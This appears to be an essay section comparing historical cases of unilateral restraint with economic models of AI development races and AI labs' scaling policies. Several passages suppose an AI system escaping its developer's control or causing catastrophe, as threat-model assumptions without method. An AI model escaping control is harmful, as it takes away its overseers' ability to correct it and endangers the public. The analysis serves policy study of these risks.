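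The other countries that had banned foreign bribery did not immediately follow the United States in pausing enforcement. In March 2025, Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint taskforce of anti-corruption prosecutors. American prosecutors settled some new cases later that year. Because Congress did not repeal the law, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, a company that paid bribes during the pause could still be prosecuted under a later administration. Nobody has good evidence yet on whether bribery increased.

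### The Atlantic slave trade

Britain gave up far more when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. British ships had carried 52% of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies, which depended on slave labour, produced 55% of the world's sugar. Both shares were rising. Many in Britain expected other nations to ban the trade soon afterwards.

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Kaufmann and Pape call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years and that about 5,000 Britons died, most of them from disease.

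| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, courts and diplomacy | 0.05% |

(The rows add up to 1.95%. The difference is exactly the figure for exports to West Africa, which the published total may leave out to avoid counting the same goods twice.)

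Most of this total is income that Britain would have earned by continuing to trade in slaves, so it depends on assumptions about how well British traders and planters would have done. It also includes the consequences of freeing the slaves in British colonies, which Parliament decided on separately in 1833. The campaign to stop everyone else from trading in slaves cost 0.05% of national income, less than a thirtieth of the total.

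Britain's refusal to trade in enslaved people achieved much less by itself than abolitionists had hoped. Traders brought 771,000 enslaved people to the colonies, the United States and Brazil in the 1790s, and an average of 525,000 a decade between 1811 and 1850. If Britain carried 52% of the earlier trade, its share was about 400,000. The total fell by 246,000, so other carriers seem to have taken over about 155,000 of Britain's share, a leakage rate of nearly 40%.

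That estimate is very rough. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 and the Royal Navy was seizing slave ships, so the British withdrawal alone must have caused only part of the drop. But demand for sugar was growing, and the trade might have expanded if Britain had stayed in it. Competitors took the sugar market. In the 35 years after abolition, output fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in rival slave economies.

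A slave ship could escape a search by the British navy by changing its flag, so Britain needed search agreements with every maritime nation. It never got them all. The United States took almost no steps to stop slavers from using its flag until 1862, and France suspended its agreement in 1845 after an outcry over British searches of French ships. So Britain used force. It began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ones in 1845, and it fought a short war with Brazil in 1850, the year Brazil began to enforce its own ban. Cuba, the last large importer, began enforcing its ban in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade.

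Martinez's *Slave Trade on Trial* gives more credit to treaties and the courts that enforced them. Treaties did give the navy a legal basis for many of its seizures, but the searches of Portuguese and Brazilian ships began after agreement had failed. Coercion also led to a war scare with the United States in 1841 and years of bad relations with France, harms that a share of national income does not measure.

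Kaufmann and Pape argue that Britain persisted largely because of its domestic politics. Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the established Church, formed the core of the anti-slavery movement. Their three largest denominations made up only about 3.5% of the adult population in 1807, but they were well organised, and the main parties were often so evenly matched that a small bloc could decide who governed. In 1807, the ruling Tories hoped that abolition would repair their reputation. In 1832, Dissenters gave the Whigs their winning margin and could then demand an end to slavery in the colonies.

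The Dissenters saw slavery as part of a corrupt order at home that also included the aristocracy and the Church hierarchy. They expected God to punish England for it, whatever France or Brazil did. Other motives mattered less. West Indian planters who had lost their own supply of slaves also supported aggressive action against foreign traders, much as American exporters later supported a bribery convention.

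Opponents tried to end the naval patrols but were outvoted. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan, which analysed the votes and found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle. This fits with Kaufmann and Pape's account, since party arithmetic can explain why there were enough votes even if individual members voted from conviction. By the 1840s, foreign resistance may have strengthened British resolve, because the campaign had become a matter of national prestige. A refuser can hold out for decades without any sign that rivals will follow if its supporters want the refusal for its own sake.

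### A pause among molecular biologists

In the 1970s, there was no law on genetic engineering. In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread the virus's genes, and Berg postponed the experiment.

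In July 1974, Berg and ten other prominent researchers published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with *recombinant DNA*, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments. No one is known to have broken the pause.

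Several things made the pause possible. Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, and the scientists most likely to do them had agreed to stop. The signers of the letter included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique. The planned meeting gave the pause a natural end, and nobody had to give up more than several months of work. If all the leading laboratories stopped together, each could expect to restart in roughly the same position relative to the others.

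Scientists also depend on one another for their rewards. Suppose a discovery is worth 10 to whoever makes it first, and a laboratory that ignores the pause raises its chance of being first from 20% to 80%. It gains 6 on average if its colleagues accept the result. If journals won't publish it and funders withdraw their grants, the laboratory gets nothing and loses the 2 it could have expected by waiting. Secrecy wouldn't help the laboratory the way it helps someone who pays a bribe, because scientists get no credit for secret results.

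Companies can profit from secret results, but few were involved yet. Stanford applied for a patent on the Boyer–Cohen technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976. That year the US National Institutes of Health made the Asilomar rules a condition of its grants, which bound most academic laboratories in the United States but not private firms.

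A similar consensus later formed on editing human embryos. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until scientists understood the risks and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

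He made his work public because he wanted recognition. Scientists around the world quickly condemned him, his university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. But by then the girls and a third child had been born. Professional sanctions work mainly by making people fear how their colleagues will react, so they fail if one person misjudges that reaction and does irreversible harm.

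Circumstances were also less favourable than in 1974. Gene-editing tools had become cheap, and He needed only a fertility clinic and a small team. Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans but did not raise the alarm. The consensus had no end date and left some room for interpretation. He cited a 2017 American expert report that accepted the possibility of trials under strict conditions.

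China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, and no other scientist has publicly claimed to have repeated the experiment. In 2025, however, at least two American start-ups announced plans to research embryo editing, promising to establish its safety before attempting a pregnancy. Investors can fund such companies even if other scientists disapprove, so restraint may now depend more on law than on the profession.

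### Electoral maps

American states redraw their districts for the House of Representatives every ten years, after the census. A party that controls the process can *gerrymander*, or draw the boundaries so that it wins more seats from the same votes. In 2010, California's voters took the power to draw these districts from the state's politicians and gave it to an independent commission. Its rules forbade it to favour any party, and its latest map, drawn in 2021, was meant to last until 2031, according to the voter guide *Prop 50 (2025)*.

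The Democrats who ran California thus lost the chance to take extra seats, while Republicans in Texas and Democrats in Illinois went on gerrymandering. California's Democratic Party had not chosen this restraint and had opposed the 2010 measure. A few other states also had commissions, but California's example did not change the politics of Texas.

In the summer of 2025, Trump urged Texas to draw a new map in the middle of the decade to win five more Republican seats. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, threatened to do the same for Democrats. Texas went ahead, and in November 64% of California's voters approved Proposition 50, which replaced the map drawn by the state's redistricting commission with one designed to take five seats from Republicans. The measure also provided for the commission to draw the districts again in 2031 and declared state support for fair redistricting, according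 to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 50, Use of Legislative Congressional Redistricting Map Amendment (2025)*. Supporters called it an emergency measure against a rigged election, while opponents said it dismantled the safeguards that kept elections fair.

Other states joined in. Nine had new maps for the 2026 election, although a court imposed Utah's and Ohio had to redraw its map under the state constitution. Some politicians refused to redraw maps to help their own party. Indiana's Republican-controlled Senate rejected a new map in December 2025, and in Maryland the Democratic president of the state Senate blocked a vote on one, according to Brookings' *Will Virginia be the final mid-decade redistricting battle*.

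Democrats then won at least 257 of the 435 House seats in November 2026. CBS News' *Challenges may lie ahead for Republicans after redistricting in Texas backfires* reports that Texas Republicans took only one of their five targets and finished with 24 seats, one fewer than before. Democrats won all five of their targets in California. Many commentators concluded that the Texas map had backfired.

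That conclusion compares the new maps with the previous election, when Republicans were much more popular. The better comparison is with what the old maps would have produced in 2026. *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?* (Trende, 2026) estimates this by working out how far each state's districts had swung since 2024 and applying the typical swing to the old boundaries. The last column below follows from those estimates.

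| Republican seats | Before | Aim of the new map | 2026 result | 2026 estimate on the old map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (38 seats) | 25 | 30 | 24 | 23 |
| North Carolina (14) | 10 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| California (52) | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 or 5 |

By this estimate, the new Texas map gained the Republicans one seat, and California's response gained the Democrats at most one. Trende calls the method imperfect. It cannot show which candidates would have run in the old districts, and he wrote on 9 November, before officials had counted every vote. For North Carolina, he also seems to have used a map that a court drew for 2022 as the old map, instead of the one used in 2024.

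This might explain why others judged North Carolina differently. A *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), found that the Republican effort backfired only there, and just barely. *Republican gerrymandering worked pretty well in Texas and Florida* (Hunt, 2026) adds Ohio to the possible failures. *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026) estimates that Republicans won several more seats nationally than they would have under the 2024 maps.

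The results of one landslide also understate the tactic's value in a close election. Before the redrawing began, Democrats needed to improve on their 2024 presidential result by 3.1 percentage points to win the House, according to Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026). By June 2026, they needed nearly 5. In *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet*, The Downballot, a newsletter that favours the Democrats, puts the figure for the final maps at 4.5. An increase of that size could decide who controls the House in a close year, and it would have been larger without California's reply.

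California's retaliation offset part of the Republican gain but came too late to prevent it. The losses fell on politicians in California rather than on the people who had drawn the Texas map. One of those politicians was Kevin Kiley, a Republican-aligned independent who had publicly opposed mid-decade redistricting in both states. American fines for bribery, by contrast, fell on the companies that had paid the bribes, which gave those companies a reason to stop.

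Political scientists interviewed for *What Democrats’ Sweeping Midterm Wins Could Mean for the Redistricting Battle* (Lee, 2026) now expect both parties to be more cautious about redistricting. This is weak evidence that retaliation deters, because the election also took away the Republicans' power to pass new maps in several states, including Texas. Democrats can now redraw more districts than Republicans. The Downballot urges them to redraw, partly to gain leverage for a national ban on gerrymandering. It also cites a report that Democrats are almost certain to redraw Wisconsin's map but less likely to act elsewhere unless Republicans act too.

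## What do models of AI competition say about one developer holding back?

The race to build AI that outperforms people at everything is not over, so there is no record of what happens to a developer that slows down on its own. Economists and philosophers have therefore built models of such a race. In most of them, the tactic in question is developing AI faster than safety work can keep up.

The best-known early model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each decides once how careful to be. Care slows a team down, and the winner's care determines how likely a disaster is. If two equally capable teams are both fully careful, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that accepts a 10% risk of disaster to get slightly ahead raises its chance of a safe win to 90%, which gives its rival a reason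 to be slightly less careful still. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much they dislike losing to one another. It also grows when they know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close also knows that taking a little more risk may decide the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, later dropped the model's assumption that the harm a disaster does to a team can never exceed the value of victory.

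### Two firms and a moving safety line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two competing firms that can each change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's AI exceeds what safety research can handle, and the risk may rise as that gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The firms care only about profits, so harm to the public doesn't affect their choices.

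In an invented example, a firm that races adds 20% a year to its own profits and takes 10% a year off its rival's, and safety advances at 0.6 times racing speed. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year. If both *pace*, meaning they advance as fast as safety does, profits grow by 6% a year without any risk. Firms that consider only profits will therefore prefer racing together, which adds 4 percentage points of growth a year, if the risk of disaster is below 4% a year.

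Because the risk can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant risk that would make racing exactly as attractive as it is with the actual, changing risk. Two cutoffs then separate three regions:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 4% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
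| Between the cutoffs | 4% to 8% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 8% | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

Here *g* is the speed of safety research, α is the growth a racing firm adds to its own profits, and β is what it takes from its rival's.

The middle region resembles the assurance game. Suppose the hazard is a constant 6% beyond the line and the firms discount future profits at 25% a year. Pacing is then worth 5.3 times a firm's current annual profit, and racing 4.8 times. But a firm whose rival will race regardless does better to race too. If the firms are level, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the risk, because the rival's AI then determines it. A firm that is ahead can gain some safe time by slowing until its rival catches up, but it gives up 8% of growth a year to avoid a 6% risk. Slowing down alone becomes worthwhile for the leader above the upper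 cutoff.

Under these cutoffs, the firms can't sustain pacing even when racing carries a disaster risk of just under 4% a year, or about a one-in-three chance over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms took any of the wider social losses into account.

Faster safety research reduces both the risk of racing and the growth that a pacing firm gives up. In the example, if safety advanced at 0.9 of racing speed, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2%. A developer that can't persuade its rivals to slow down might therefore do more for restraint by sharing safety research with them.

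A pause also has to come early enough. An AI that is already beyond the line stays dangerous until safety catches up, even during a pause. If safety is too far behind, the leading firm would lose so much by waiting that it keeps racing, even if it would have paced from a safer starting point.

### Why a lone pause can still help

Suppose two firms are level and on the safety line, and one pauses. Its rival could run ahead, but a disaster would end the rival's profits too, so the rival has its own reason to wait or go carefully. The paused firm benefits from that caution without any agreement. Fudenberg and Koh apply this reasoning repeatedly. If the first firm can count on some protection later in the race, the second can count on more protection now, and so on back to the start. Under certain conditions, including that safety advances at more than half of racing speed, this guarantees each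 firm a minimum payoff in every equilibrium and limits the probability of a disaster by any given date.

The protection is only against disaster. The rival may still take the lead, along with the customers and profits that come with it. If the risk of disaster is small, the rival will not fear it enough to hold back.

The effect also depends on which firm slows down. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows while the firm behind races until it catches up, and then both pace. If the firm behind also slowed, the leader would have to wait longer, which would make waiting less attractive. A lagging developer that holds back may therefore make it harder for the leader to do the same.

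### Hidden progress

Firms can pace together only if each would notice the other racing soon enough to respond. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can't see each other's AI until it is deployed, a fixed time after it is built. A firm that secretly races builds a lead during this delay, and its rival can't erase that lead by racing later. In the example, an 18-month delay gives the secret racer a lead of about seven months of full-speed work.

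The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the risk. With the same growth and discount rates as before, it is:

| Annual risk of disaster beyond the safety line | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 4.5% | 8 months |
| 5% | 18 months |
| 6% | 3.5 years |

When the effective hazard is 8% or higher, pacing can continue however long the delay, because a firm would rather pace than race even against an opponent it can't see. Below 4%, being able to see the opponent makes no difference.

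An outside evaluator who works inside a firm and reports on its unreleased AI would shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to such openness. But in this version of their model, an AI creates no risk until it is deployed. If a system could escape during internal testing, hidden progress would be more dangerous for everyone, including the firm that hides it.

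### Three labs and a large prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is much less hopeful about acting alone. In the model, three labs race through a *takeoff period*, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' businesses. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a large commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's chances.

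When the labs race, each spends half its computing power on capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut the research share to 0.06%, which would lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Progress would continue because the labs' total computing power doubles every six months.

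The labs race so fast for two reasons. Each lab takes account of only a third of the risk it adds, since the other two thirds fall on its rivals. Each also wants to win the prize itself, even though one of the group will win it anyway. Gan measures the result by the smallest reduction in total hazard for which a lab will accept one more month of delay. (Total hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small.) This threshold is 0.25% under the common rule and 8.3% for a racing lab. The prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the difference.

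Gan then holds one lab at a lower research share and works out how the other two respond.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share of its two rivals | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three labs did the same | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one lab holds back alone, total hazard falls less than a third as much as it would if a rule held every lab to the same restraint. The rivals slow down a little in response rather than speeding up, so leakage is slightly negative. In the first row, about four-fifths of the fall in total hazard comes directly from the restrained lab, and the rest comes from its rivals' response.

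The rivals slow down because they are now more likely to win the prize and so have more to lose in a catastrophe. But they also have a reason to speed up, since a head start matters more to two close rivals than to three. When one of three labs holds back slightly, the two effects cancel exactly if the prize is worth three times the rest of a lab's business, as Gan assumes. If the prize is worth less, the rivals speed up.

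Gan doesn't report how much a lab loses by holding back, but his payoff formula can be used to estimate it. A lab that cuts its research share to 10% or 5% loses only about 2% or 3% of its expected payoff, because a lower risk of catastrophe almost makes up for its worse chance of winning. If it cuts its share to 0.06%, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1% and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while the payoff of each of its two rivals more than doubles.

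Requiring labs to use more of their computing power for safety wouldn't slow them down. If each had to use 25% for safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the rule would allow. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, won't slow the race.

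### What the 75% is worth

Gan's numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and then set the strength of the incentive to win so that they would choose to do so. The model therefore takes the 18 months as an input and produces the 69 months and the single-lab results.

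Lowering the assumed risk from 75% to 25% shrinks the case for a common rule without removing it.

| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Reduction from the rule, in percentage points | 69 | 21 |
| Hazard reduction a racing lab requires per month of delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Part of the gap due to the prize, averaged over two methods | 65% | 44% |

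At a racing risk of 25%, the problem is mostly that each lab ignores the risk it imposes on the others, so making labs liable for that risk would help relatively more than shrinking the prize. Gan gives single-lab results only for the 75% case. The surveys of AI researchers he cites give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, although these are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff. If the racing risk were below about 12%, labs would not choose the 50% research share, however strong or weak the prize's pull.

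### Pledges with a penalty

A voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold in Gan's model. If all three labs cut their research share to 0.06%, a lab that secretly returned to 5% would raise its expected payoff by about 70% under the same payoff formula. Deterring it would require a penalty larger than the value of the lab's entire business apart from the prize.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) studied penalties of this kind in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They simulated a population of developers in which successful strategies spread. Punishing every developer who took risks sometimes suppressed fast development that would have done more good than harm. They then let developers choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely, and punished only those who broke it. This encouraged safe conduct without the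 same loss of useful innovation.

The penalty commits the developers to holding back only if someone can detect a breach and punish it. If the prize includes power over the enforcer, as in the power-shift problem, there may be no fine large enough to deter a breach.

### When would a state stop?

Roussel and colleagues model two states that could build *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Each state can race or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the AI, which is catastrophic for both states. A safe win is worth 1, losing to a rival that takes everything is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, so *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat.

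Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 once *C* is above about 1.6. Pausing while the other state races requires a much larger *C*, because most of the risk remains. Their formulas give these thresholds for two equal states:

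| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value | above 0.8 | above 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but the outcome is less certain | above 0.8 | above 2.2 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, as in the assurance game. Above the second, each pauses whatever the other does. A government should therefore pause alone, even in the least favourable row, if it thinks the harm of human extinction is at least ten times the difference in value between victory and defeat.

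Unequal states may behave differently. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader then does best to pause even though its rival will race, because it is still likely to win and racing would put that at risk. The rival races because it has little chance otherwise. Each state's choice is best whatever the other does. The game therefore differs from chicken, where each player's best choice depends on the other's, although the outcome looks similar, with the stronger player holding back.

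A state that pauses in this model can still win safely, so the "moratorium" is closer to careful development than to a halt. Each state chooses only once, and the 15% is a rough figure from surveys whose answers varied widely. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

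### People in a laboratory race

Most of these models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 people finished. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The table shows what a player earned in each round.

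| | Rival chose Safe | Rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split it. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

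Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants didn't play more safely at 90% than at 60%. Their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. They chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, which the researchers added later.

The payoffs may explain why the higher risks deterred so few people. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player takes the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing everything, and earns about 99 on average. A small lead is worth so much that a high risk for always choosing Unsafe does little to discourage choosing it once.

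The rival's last choice mattered most. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high after the rival had just chosen it. This fits the behaviour of the conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment, and suggests that a visible safe choice can encourage the rival to choose safely too.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were lower the further behind they were. The researchers hadn't planned these tests and warn against interpreting the results as cause and effect.

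In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people, and most models' play varied far less than people's did. It isn't clear that the models understood the race. An eighth, smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the game only 22% of the time. These results are a poor guide to how AI systems would advise a real developer.

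### Why the models disagree

A firm that pauses alone can hold back its rival in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Gan's model it recovers barely a quarter of the benefit of a rule. The results differ partly because the studies make different assumptions about where the danger comes from and who bears it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most capable AI creates risk, so a firm that slows down from a tie can reduce risk only through its rival's response. In Gan's model, every lab's AI adds risk, so any one of three equal labs can remove up to a third of it alone. In the experiment, a player's risk-taking can bring disaster only on that player. Real developers probably face a mix of these risks, since a stolen or misused AI need not be the most capable one. None of the models of firms counts what the public would lose, and including that loss would make restraint more attractive to any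 developer that cared about it.

The size of the prize matters at least as much. In Gan's model, if a head start were half as decisive, racing labs would cut their research share from 50% to 8% and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%, a bigger reduction than one lab achieves by almost stopping. A developer that expects customers to switch easily to whichever AI is best has less to fear from finishing second than one that expects the winner to control everything.

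The models' results on openness also seem to conflict. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy increases it. The results differ because teams in the 2016 model choose their level of care once, so they can use the information only to judge how many corners to cut. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can also use it to check that a rival is still pacing itself, and to respond if it isn't. In Gan's model, labs that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Real publication would be slower and less complete, and would also help foreign competitors. A developer that wants to reassure its rivals might therefore reveal how fast it is moving without publishing how to build its systems.

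Finally, a developer loses less by pausing if it can resume. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival will never pace, and goes back to racing. Its payoff is only 1.5% lower than if it had raced throughout. Gan's restrained lab has to keep the same research share for the whole takeoff period, so it can't limit its losses this way. The freedom to resume also deters a rival from racing, just as the threat of going back to bribery kept the five firms from paying bribes. A developer that pauses keeps this freedom only if it retains the staff and computing power it would need to start again.

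## What have AI developers done when rivals would not follow?

Since 2023, leading AI developers have promised to stop training if safety work fell behind, rejected a military customer's terms, and halted work on their newest models. Losing a contract or stopping a training run is better evidence of restraint than a promise with no penalty for breaking it, because the company has already given something up.

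### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons. The research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

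Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and to some extent they did. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require such frameworks. Under the policy, Anthropic also had to build filters that block requests about chemical and biological weapons. The company says the safeguards it had needed so far came at a reasonable cost, so rivals that followed its example were not taking on a large sacrifice.

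Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause, partly because the danger levels had proved hard to measure. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies have not settled the question, and by the time they finish, more powerful models are available. A company that cannot tell whether the risk is high has a weak case for asking its rivals to stop.

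Anthropic also argued that the American government now cared more about competitiveness than about safety, and that some safeguards were more than any company could manage alone. It cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard of protection against model theft as "currently not possible".

The new policy separates Anthropic's plans for itself, which don't depend on its rivals, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its safety goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic will report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause would then depend on the company's position relative to its competitors as well as on the danger.

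In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, though he thought it better to do so openly than to break them quietly later. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had already answered such complaints by saying that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, although readers could easily get the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on that post on the forum LessWrong pointed to an earlier explanation of such commitments, which promised delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless others aren't delaying".

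If the insider is right, the pledge never bound Anthropic, and anyone who took it as unconditional gave it too much weight. Anthropic also rewrote the pledge before reaching the levels at which it expected to have trouble complying, so nobody found out whether the company would have stopped while its rivals went on.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, included an explicit exception in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

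This policy applies the replaceability argument. If criminals can already get what they need from a careless rival's system, a strict filter on OpenAI's system protects few people. The argument is weaker for accidents, because a system that escapes its developer's control adds its own danger however many other unsafe systems exist, as in Gan's model of three labs.

The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the careless rival's is also weak by itself. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could drop to 41% and still be the more protective of the two. How far it weakened its filters would therefore depend almost entirely on its own judgement about overall risk. The clause also does little to deter a careless rival, because weaker safeguards at OpenAI would do the rival no particular harm.

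### Anthropic and the Department of War

Two days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused a demand from the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

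Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with the company (Fortune, 2026). In March, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the government normally keeps this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The label also lets the department bar its other contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according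 to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed the figure.

Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI also had contracts with the Department of War, and Anthropic was the last of the four not supplying a new internal military network, Fortune reported. OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for "all lawful purposes". In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI says it will run the models only in the cloud, not on devices that could serve as autonomous weapons. It also says it will check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, which cover domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-risk decisions. The Decoder points out that "all lawful purposes" leaves a lot of leeway, and that it was unclear why the department accepted these limits from OpenAI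 but not from Anthropic.

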